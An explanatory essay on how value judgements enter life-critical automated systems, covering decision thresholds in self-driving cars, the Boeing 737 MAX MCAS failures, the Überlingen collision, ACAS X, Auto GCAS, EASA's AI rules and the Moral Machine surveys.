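# AI in life-critical decisions: whether it can be trusted, and whose morality it follows

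## How moral judgements enter a life-critical system

A life-critical decision is one that a machine makes or shapes and that can kill or seriously injure someone if it is wrong. Flight software makes such a decision when it pushes an airliner's nose down, as does driving software when it brakes, or fails to brake, for someone at the roadside. Software that proposes missile targets shapes one. Some of these systems follow rules that engineers wrote. Others use machine learning, deriving their behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from written rules.

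People who ask whether they can trust a life-critical AI system are often asking two questions at once. The first is whether the system is reliable, meaning that it does what its makers set it to do often enough in the conditions it will meet. Tests, crash statistics and accident investigations help answer that. Crash statistics can't answer the second question, which is who set the system's aim and what gave them the authority to set it for the people at risk.

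In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) similarly separates the technical problem of building values into a machine so that it reliably acts on them from the normative problem of which values to build in. Gabriel points out that a system could be safe and reliable and still be far from what people want. Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows the economists' model of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent. A machine can have several principals at once, including the company that sells it, the person who uses it and the people it affects. Even if it performs almost perfectly and everyone can see what it does, it can still serve one group at the expense of another. For example, a car that brakes exactly as its settings require is reliable,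 but those settings may trade pedestrians' safety for passengers' comfort at a rate no pedestrian accepted.

### The cost function and the threshold

Value judgements enter a life-critical system through its cost function, its decision threshold, its training data, and the rules for where and how people use it. A cost function is the formula a system uses to score possible outcomes, so that it can pick the one with the lowest score. A decision threshold is the probability at which the system acts.

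A car's camera picks up a shape. The software cannot be certain what it is, so it produces a probability p that the shape is a pedestrian. Braking for a plastic bag has a cost, C1: a jolt, a delay, some risk that the vehicle behind runs into the car. Driving on into a person has a much larger cost, C2. Say that correct choices cost nothing. If the car brakes, it incurs C1 only when the shape was not a person, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it drives on, the expected cost is p × C2. Braking is the cheaper option when

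p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1, or, rearranged, when p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The right-hand side is the threshold. The computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version, which also allows for correct choices that cost something. Now give two cars the same camera and the same detector, show them the same shape, and let both estimate p at 0.5%:

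| C1 (needless braking) | C2 (hitting someone) | Threshold | Expected cost of braking | Expected cost of driving on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.1% | 0.995 | 4.995 | brakes |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.995 | 0.495 | drives on |

Only the ratio of the costs matters because, as Elkan notes, multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves all the decisions unchanged. Choosing a ratio of 999 to 1 means judging one collision with a person to be as bad as 999 needless stops, and no test of cameras or brakes could confirm or refute that judgement. Engineers can measure how often needless stops cause rear-end crashes, and the result should inform C1, but somebody still has to weigh injuries to people in the car behind against injuries to people in front.

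Developers who refuse to put a value on a life still need a threshold for when the car brakes. A threshold of zero would stop the car for every shadow, and any higher threshold implies some ratio between the harm of hitting someone and the harm of stopping for nothing. Leaving the software's default settings alone implies a ratio too. Standard learning methods aim to make as few mistakes as possible, whatever the kind of mistake, and Elkan points out that this amounts to a threshold of 0.5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the same default and warns that it is probably not the best choice for the task at hand. A car with this threshold would drive on towards a shape that was 49% likely to be a child, because the threshold counts hitting someone as no worse than stopping for nothing.

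Costs can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to morality. Elkan found such a mistake in a cost table published with a set of German loan data. A bank that turns an applicant down has the same cash whether or not that person would have repaid, but the table gave the two cases different costs because its compilers had measured them from different starting points. A good auditor would catch this kind of error, which is a matter of reliability, but could not say whether 99 or 999 is right.

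The person who builds the model usually makes the moral judgement. The Prindle Institute (2021), an ethics centre at DePauw University, summarises an argument for this view by the philosopher Koray Karaca. A modeller can train a system to treat all errors alike or to count some as worse than others, and assigns the weights. Whoever accepts the finished model and applies it makes a second judgement.

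### Training data and the rules of use

Engineers can change how readily a system acts by changing its training data instead of its threshold. Suppose a learning method has a built-in threshold of 0.5, and the engineers want it to act when the chance of a pedestrian is only 0.1%. Elkan proved that they can do this by multiplying the number of non-pedestrian examples by p\*/(1 − p\*), where p\* is the threshold they want. Here the result is 1/999, so they keep one of every 999 pictures of an empty road. Pedestrians then become so common in the training set that the system labels even a very doubtful shape as a pedestrian. If the engineers keep one picture in 99 instead, the system acts at 1%. Choosing how many pictures to delete looks like routine data preparation, but it has the same effect here as choosing what value to place on a life.

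Elkan also argued that rebalancing has little effect in practice for two common families of learning method. He advised engineers to leave the data as they are and compute the decision openly from probabilities and costs. This advice has political as well as technical merit, because an outsider can find and dispute a number in a settings file far more easily than a pattern of pictures missing from the data.

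Another hope is that the machine can learn the numbers from how people behave, so nobody has to choose them. Gabriel replies that someone must still choose which people it learns from. For a car, someone would have to decide whether to include all drivers, even the drunk and the reckless, or only the good ones, and who would pick the good ones. What people do also doesn't prove what they ought to do. Gabriel adds that observed choices provide little information about rare situations, such as emergencies, and these matter most for a life-critical system.

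Developers of large language models, AI systems that learn to produce language from large amounts of text, face the same difficulty when they pay people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to fit the ratings. Somebody recruits the raters and writes their instructions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) treats such ratings as a technique for putting values into a machine, which a company can use whether moral experts or the affected public chose those values. The technique cannot settle whether the experts or the public should choose them.

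The rules of use lie outside the software. Within set conditions, an automated driving system needs no human driver. Somebody has to choose those conditions, including the roads, weather and top speed, and that choice determines who is exposed to the machine's errors. The people who make it can also undo the other settings without noticing. Suppose a detector was trained on country roads, where one doubtful shape in a hundred is a person, and the company then sends the car into a town where one in ten is. If people and objects look the same in both places, a formula of Elkan's shows that a shape the detector scores at 0.05% has a true probability of about 0.55%. With the cautious threshold of 0.1%, the car drives on, although by its own cost function it should brake. A manager caused this error by approving the new town, without changing the costs or the threshold.

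Not every design choice in an algorithm is a moral one. In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) examines the argument that values must guide the choice of algorithm because data never determine a single one. Sterkenburg finds some versions of this argument too quick, because designers often have reasons that concern only getting the facts right, but also finds that putting those reasons into practice brings in value judgements of other kinds.

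### People in, on and out of the loop

Rules of use also determine what people do while the system runs. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without approval, but a person can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no one approves actions or intervenes.

On-the-loop supervision works only if the human has enough time to intervene. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres a second, so if the supervisor takes a second and a half to notice a problem and react, the car travels about 21 metres before the intervention begins. For any hazard closer than that, the human is out of the loop, even if the manual describes the system as on-the-loop.

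An in-the-loop arrangement depends on attention, and here the trouble is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They act on its false alarms, and they overlook what it failed to flag. Imagine a system that makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who examines each one afresh and catches three errors in four lets 5 through. A reviewer who has watched the first 200 turn out fine, and approves the rest on sight, lets most of the 20 through, and the log shows a human approval beside every one. (Who answers for the result is a further problem, which philosophers discuss as the responsibility gap.)

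Even a careful reviewer has limited control, because the screen shows only the cases that passed the threshold. The reviewer can reject a false alarm but cannot identify someone whom the system scored too low. Approving outputs one at a time also does not give the reviewer a say in the ratio that produced them.

### What "the right thing" could mean

If the ratio is public, people can argue about which number is correct. Whether there is a correct number depends on what makes a moral claim correct, and philosophers disagree about that. Realists hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion. Relativists hold that right and wrong depend on a society's norms. Proceduralists hold that, at least for public rules, the right answer is whatever a fair procedure yields. The question arises, for example, when a car crosses from a country where people favour 999 to 1 into one where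 they favour 99 to 1.

For a realist, at most one of the two countries is right, and the car should not change its ratio merely because opinion changes at the border. Its behaviour may still change for factual reasons. If drivers in the second country follow more closely, needless braking is more dangerous there and C1 goes up. The position's practical weakness is that nobody can show which ratio is the true one. Steingrüber and Baum list three doubts: whether there is a moral truth, whether there is only one, and whether anybody has a reliable way to discover it. A manufacturer would have to resolve all three to defend its setting as simply correct.

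A relativist would say the car should switch at the border, because 999 is right on one side and 99 on the other. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Pamela Robinson (2023) observes that on such a view people from different cultures may not be disagreeing, since each is saying something true about what is moral for them. But a relativist has to say whose society counts. The pedestrian might be a tourist from the first country, and so might the passengers. Gabriel makes the more serious objection that only a naive relativism would give whoever governs a territory the right to decide how AI works there, however oppressive the use.

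A proceduralist would also let the car switch to the second country's number, provided that each country reached its number fairly, because a different public made the decision there. The two views differ when the second country's number matches local opinion but was set by a ministry that listened only to carmakers. A relativist can accept that number, but a proceduralist would want the decision made again. If the two countries share a lot of traffic, a proceduralist might want them to decide jointly on a single number.

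### Gabriel's argument and the trouble with procedures

Gabriel's own position is of this third kind. Gabriel argues that no current moral theory is likely to be the whole truth, because each of the main candidates either has implications that most people find unacceptable or leaves too much undecided. Even if one of them were true, its supporters could not convince everybody by evidence and reasoning alone, because reasonable people hold different views about how to live. The political philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building the theory into powerful machines would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel calls the problem "political not metaphysical", and the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair while they still disagree about morality.

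Gabriel suggests three ways to choose moral principles. The first is to start from what different traditions already share, above all human rights. The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. The third is to combine people's views, through voting or other methods. For the braking car, the veil looks the most promising, because someone who might turn out to be either the passenger or the pedestrian has no obvious reason to favour the passenger.

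Robinson objects that people can disagree about the procedure too. In one example, someone might claim that self-interested people behind the veil of ignorance would choose self-driving cars that minimise harm and give their passengers no special weight. Others can dispute that claim, and can also ask why an imaginary choice should bind anyone if most actual people prefer a car that protects its passengers. Steingrüber and Baum describe a related "bootstrapping problem". Any vote or debate needs rules, such as counting every vote equally, and those rules rest on moral assumptions that some affected people may reasonably reject.

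In the braking example, the method of combining people's answers can decide whether the car brakes. Suppose ten people set C2, with C1 fixed at 1. Four want 999 and six want 99. A majority vote sets C2 at 99, which gives a threshold of 1%, so the car drives on at a probability of 0.5%. Averaging the answers sets C2 at 459, which gives a threshold of about 0.22%, so the car brakes. Both methods start from the same opinions and count everyone equally. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that adding up people's views moves the moral weighing somewhere else, often where it is hard to see, rather than replacing it.

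Robinson also discusses a rival approach that treats the split as evidence about the moral truth and hedges. With 40% confidence in 999 and 60% in 99, it also gives 459, so the car brakes. But this approach assumes there is a moral truth, which is one of the points in dispute. Robinson concludes that designers should choose between such methods by asking which carries less moral risk.

The objection seems to weaken Gabriel's argument without defeating it. A fair procedure does not avoid moral disagreement, but people who will never agree on what a life is worth do sometimes agree on how to hold a vote. A developer who picks 99 alone does not avoid the disagreement either, and fewer people are then in a position to object.

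Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that popular values can be bad, so AI needs a minimum standard that public preference cannot lower. That standard is competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They leave room for legitimate differences above that minimum. This gives little guidance on the braking ratio, because a car could be competent, honest and lawful with a ratio of 99 or 999.

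### Who could decide

The candidates for setting the number have quite different claims to it.

- The developer knows the system best and decides by default. It also has money at stake. Passengers who dislike needless braking are its customers, and most of the pedestrians who benefit from it are not.
- The user carries some of the risk and has some moral claim to protect their own life first. A dial on the dashboard would let that user set the ratio for strangers as well. Steingrüber and Baum argue that a machine's built-in values coerce its users only if they cannot easily go elsewhere, for instance to a differently designed machine. A buyer can choose another car. A pedestrian cannot choose which car comes round the corner.
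- Voters could decide directly, and researchers have already collected public opinion on crash dilemmas on a large scale, most famously in the online experiment called the Moral Machine. Gabriel's case for voting is that it confers legitimacy: people have actually endorsed the result. Whether it produces better answers is less clear. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows, but only if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Steingrüber and Baum note that real electorates almost never meet those conditions, and that the theorem assumes there is a right answer.
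- A legislature can hear evidence, bind everyone on its territory and lose the next election. It tends to write in general terms, though, and "reasonable care" still leaves someone further down to type in 99 or 999.
- The military sets the rules for its own weapons, under the law of war and its government's orders. The people those weapons endanger mostly belong to another public and have no vote in the matter.
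- Experts can work out what each ratio would do. On which ratio is right they divide, as everyone else does.

Steingrüber and Baum doubt that experts or the public can make these judgements alone, and suggest dividing the work. For the car, engineers might estimate how many collisions and needless stops each ratio would cause, and the people exposed to them, or their representatives, might then choose a ratio. LaCroix would add a permanent way for those people to reopen the choice once the cars are on the road. All of this takes time, but the software needs a ratio by the day the first car is sold, so it uses the developer's until someone else chooses one.

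## Aircraft that overrule or instruct their pilots

Aviation has the longest record of machines overruling or instructing people when a mistake can kill. Most of this automation follows rules that engineers wrote, or looks up answers in a table they computed beforehand, rather than using machine learning. The record still matters for newer systems because investigators have established in unusual detail what the software did, what its makers assumed about the crew, and who approved those assumptions.

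### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that US regulators first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the nose was already high, and Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the original version of MCAS worked.

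MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the measured angle rose above a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Once the angle fell below the threshold, it tilted the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

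The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure made this a central criticism in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It also found that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing learned of this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

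### The rating and the imagined pilot

Boeing had to rate how bad it would be if MCAS activated when it should not, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. It chose "major", which meant that the fault would be rare and might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. The rating determined how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training would be. A milder rating justified less protection, much as treating hitting someone as less serious would in the braking example.

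According to the NTSB, the rating was based on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, act at once to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing applied these assumptions to all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Boeing's engineers tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. But they did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced one fault with fairly clear symptoms and, unlike those in the accidents, did not have to work out which of several simultaneous alarms mattered.

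In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Accounts differ on whether Boeing then reassessed the system. The NTSB reports that pilots assessed the hazard again in a motion simulator and that the rating stayed the same. The House committee found that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system or to analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had not tested repeated false activations in a simulator, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. AirlineRatings adds that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees of movement either, because of the lower rating. Any second assessment seems to have been narrow.

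The assumed reaction time was also short. The House committee puts the figure in federal guidance at four seconds, and the Indonesian investigators put it at three. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". On the first flight that crashed, the first nose-down movement lasted ten seconds, so a pilot that slow would not have responded before it ended. At least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 included the test result. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

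### Who approved it

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, known as authorized representatives. In 2013 one of them agreed to a Boeing plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might require more certification work and pilot training. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

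Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. Under a 2011 contract, it owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the sum at stake was between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

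The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, often in accusatory language, but government auditors reached similar conclusions in calmer terms. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the delegation system did not ensure enough independence. Boeing could therefore decide how much to rely on a pilot's reflexes while largely staying within the rules.

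### Two crashes and a dispute about the crews

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted, faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

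On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, and the readings of its two sensors soon differed by 59 degrees. This crew did discuss the cutout switches, and the flight recorder indicates that they used them. But the stabiliser still held the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed brief electric movements of the stabiliser, consistent with someone switching the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total to 346.

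Some observers blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. According to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators named a lack of proper pilot training as a major contributor, alongside mechanical and design problems.

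Others replied that the design assumed an idealised pilot. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress it was "presumptuous" to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, argued at the same hearing that pilots must handle emergencies, but manufacturers should first build aircraft without hidden traps.

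The flight data support the reply better than the testimony does. The NTSB compared both accident flights with the Lion Air flight the day before the first accident. It found that the three crews responded differently and that none of them, including the crew that survived, responded as Boeing had assumed. Better training might still have saved one or both aircraft, and the third pilot's success suggests that the situation was recoverable. But Boeing sold the MAX worldwide, and had removed MCAS from the manual that pilots would have trained from. A manufacturer that chooses how skilled a pilot to design for also chooses to leave the risk with passengers whose pilots are less skilled.

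The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. It approved the redesigned MAX in November 2020. HSToday reports that this time the FAA itself determined whether the changes met its rules, instead of delegating that to Boeing.

### Überlingen, where only one crew followed the machine

MCAS overrode pilots, most of whom did not know it existed. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instead announces instructions and leaves the flying to the pilots. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and projects their paths in straight lines. If two aircraft are likely to come too close within a short time, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb. When both carry TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

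On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, but the air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend. According to the BFU, the German accident investigators, one member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, and another answered that the controller "is guiding us down". The Tupolev descended, and so did the Boeing, whose crew followed TCAS.

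The Boeing's system then called for a steeper descent and, 14 seconds later, the Tupolev's called for a steeper climb. The aircraft collided eight seconds after that. According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), 71 people died.

The rules did not make clear whom the two crews should obey. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the BFU found international rules on responding to these advisories ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. A crew could therefore follow its training and still do the opposite of what the other crew expected. Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for air traffic control there, received the heaviest criticism and accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. The Tupolev's pilots were also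 criticized.

In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the BFU argued that the design of TCAS requires crews to follow its advisories, even against the controller's instructions. The 737 MAX pilots needed to override the automation, but TCAS gives two crews complementary instructions, so a crew that substitutes its own judgement also removes the protection of the people in the other aircraft. Neither crew could see from its own cockpit what the other had been told. Requiring crews to obey TCAS makes sense if they all follow the same rule and the advice is usually good.

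The software was also partly at fault. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that the Tupolev was not complying and told the Boeing to climb instead. It did not because its logic assumed pilots would behave in a set way. Engineers later corrected the logic for reversing instructions in version 7.1, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009).

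TCAS's wider record is good. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, estimated that jet transports have one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, which is more than 11,000 years of continuous flight. Better radar and air traffic control also contributed to this rate, so it does not measure the effect of TCAS alone.

### ACAS X and the price of an alert

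Engineers had tuned TCAS by hand for so many years that nobody could justify some of its rules anymore. For its successor, ACAS X, a team at Lincoln Laboratory wrote down what the system should avoid and had a computer work out the rules. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a cost function with large costs for near mid-air collisions and small costs for alerting the pilots. Reversing an instruction, or demanding a faster climb or descent, also has a cost. The computer finds the action with the lowest expected total cost in each situation.

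The relative size of these costs decides when pilots hear an alert. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let a collision cost 1,000 and an alert cost 1. Suppose that the risk of collision is 0.6% if the system stays silent and 0.1% if it tells the pilots to climb. Silence has an expected cost of 0.006 × 1,000 = 6. The alert costs 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2, so the system issues it. Now raise the cost of an alert to 10. Silence still costs 6, but the alert costs 11, and the system stays silent. In general, it alerts when

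p₀ − p₁ > A / C,

where p₀ and p₁ are the collision risks without and with the manoeuvre, A is the cost of an alert and C is the cost of a collision. The braking car had a similar threshold, except that here the manoeuvre can fail too.

This rule covers a single moment, but ACAS X also has to consider whether to wait. It uses dynamic programming, a method that starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. Go back one second in the example, with an alert again carrying a penalty of 1, and suppose there is an even chance that the other aircraft will turn away by itself. If it doesn't, the system can still alert a second later, with an expected penalty of 2. Waiting therefore has an average penalty of 1. Alerting now has a penalty of 1 plus an amount for any remaining collision risk, so waiting is slightly better. If a late climb worked less well and left a risk of 0.3%, the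 average penalty for waiting would be 2, and an immediate alert that left a risk of only 0.05% would be better, at 1.5.

The real model may need as many as 10 million states, each a combination of positions and speeds, but in 2012 a desktop computer could produce the full table in about ten minutes. In flight, the system looks up the best action once a second. It also uses probabilities for how pilots and aircraft behave, so its advice can allow for a pilot who responds late or not at all. This directly addresses the problem at Überlingen. Boeing's assessment of MCAS made no similar allowance for pilots' responses.

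Minimising penalties can produce advice that looks harsh. In a simplified model that Kochenderfer and colleagues plot for two aircraft in level flight, the best action with fewer than five seconds left is to give no alert. The model penalises an alert even when a collision is close, and by then the pilots would probably have no time to use it. The model is only an illustration and does not show how the finished system behaves.

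The new collision avoidance system penalises alerts partly for safety, because pilots who hear too many needless ones may stop acting on them, and partly for the convenience of crews and of controllers whose traffic gets disrupted. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes tuning the system's penalties first to increase safety and reduce alerts, and then to make the system acceptable in everyday operations. The penalties therefore look more like settings that engineers adjusted until the system behaved well than like a considered judgement of what a life is worth. Passengers had no obvious part in setting them, but aviation specialists can at least inspect and dispute them, which they could hardly do with TCAS's old rules.

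### A fighter jet that takes the controls

If an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up, even if the pilot is unconscious. Flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

Its designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. In practice it waits until very late, since a fighter pilot may have good reason to fly low and fast.

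Ranking aims is different from adding up penalties, which is what ACAS X does. Taken literally, the ranking would forbid even a tiny risk of harmful interference, however many crashes the system prevented, and software that never activated would satisfy the first two aims perfectly. The designers must have accepted some small chance of an unwanted pull-up, so the ranking still involves a trade-off, but it requires strong grounds for the system to intervene. MCAS would have failed to meet the first two aims on both of its fatal flights.

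*Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, has the latest count and credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Combined with the 75% share, this would mean preventing nearly three in four F-16 pilot deaths. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of saves does not show how often it intervened wrongly or too late. Still, when an F-16 pulls up with an unconscious pilot on board, that is fairly strong evidence that the system saved that pilot.

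It is also easier to decide who should have authority here than in an airliner. The pilot can override the system, as Defence Blog notes, and is usually the person whose life is at stake. Airline passengers depend on a crew and a manufacturer they cannot override.

### Europe's rules for machine learning

Machine learning makes certification harder, because engineers can't trace all of a system's behaviour back to written requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone through several drafts of an answer. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes these levels:

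| Level | What the system may do | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gather and analyse information, with no link to decisions | no direct interaction |
| 1 | assist with information or decisions | decides |
| 2 | make decisions or take actions automatically | oversees |
| 3 | run operations automatically | intervenes little or not at all in real time |

A camera system that helps a pilot line up with a runway would be at Level 1. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, published in November 2025, prepares for Levels 1 and 2 and covers systems that learn from data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). MCAS would probably have fallen outside the proposal because it applied a fixed rule to a sensor reading.

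In the proposal, EASA asks developers for evidence about their training data, the system's reliability within stated limits, and the role of the people using it. EASA acknowledges that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong. That question would have been useful in the case of the four-second pilot. EASA also lists ethics among its themes, meaning mainly fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence, but this does not settle how many needless alerts are acceptable to prevent one collision.

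These measures do not yet form a complete set of binding rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. That proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to each part of aviation, but EASA's September list of recent work does not include it. Meanwhile, according to its AI roadmap, EASA applies its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions.

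Level 3 is further off. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that explores operations in which the human is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. So the framework now being written into regulation would let a learned system assist a crew, or act while people oversee it, but not fly without them. For advanced automation, EASA still lists who remains responsible for a decision as a question regulators should ask.

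## The Moral Machine and the idea of letting the public vote

Passengers had no obvious part in setting the penalties in ACAS X, but psychologists did ask the public what the software in self-driving cars should do. Some computer scientists then proposed using the answers to decide what it does. Most of the questions were versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable accident. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in a 1967 discussion of abortion, according to LaCroix's *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022).

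### Approving of a car and buying one

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents, run between June and November 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants said it would be more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

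People answered differently when asked what they would buy. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that put its passengers first and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to own, but only 33 as a car to buy.

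Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone gains if all cars minimise casualties, but each buyer is tempted to choose one that doesn't. Governments often solve such problems with regulation, such as requiring vaccination before school. But participants' average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one legally required to minimise casualties.

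Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. As an invented example, suppose that human drivers in one region would kill 1,000 people a year if they did all the driving, self-protective automated cars would kill 100, and casualty-minimising ones would kill 95. If 60% of traffic switches to self-protective cars, 460 people die each year. If the law allows only casualty-minimising automated cars and 20% of traffic switches, 819 die. The casualty-minimising algorithm prevents one death a year at that level of adoption, but the slower switch causes 360 more.

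These were stated intentions about a product that almost nobody could buy in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that opinion may shift. Purchase also matters less if people hail automated taxis instead of owning cars. The surveys still raise a difficulty for anyone who wants cars to follow public opinion, because what people wanted as citizens differed from what they wanted as customers, so a referendum would record different preferences from sales figures.

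### How the Moral Machine worked

The three researchers and several colleagues then built the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyse 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill a group of one to five characters. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred.

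The researchers varied nine attributes. Six of them each served as the main contrast between the groups in some dilemmas: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low social status, and female or male. The software set the other three at random in every dilemma: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each main contrast and one entirely random. Awad and colleagues calculate that the nine attributes and 20 characters allowed about 26 million different dilemmas, not counting the entirely random ones.

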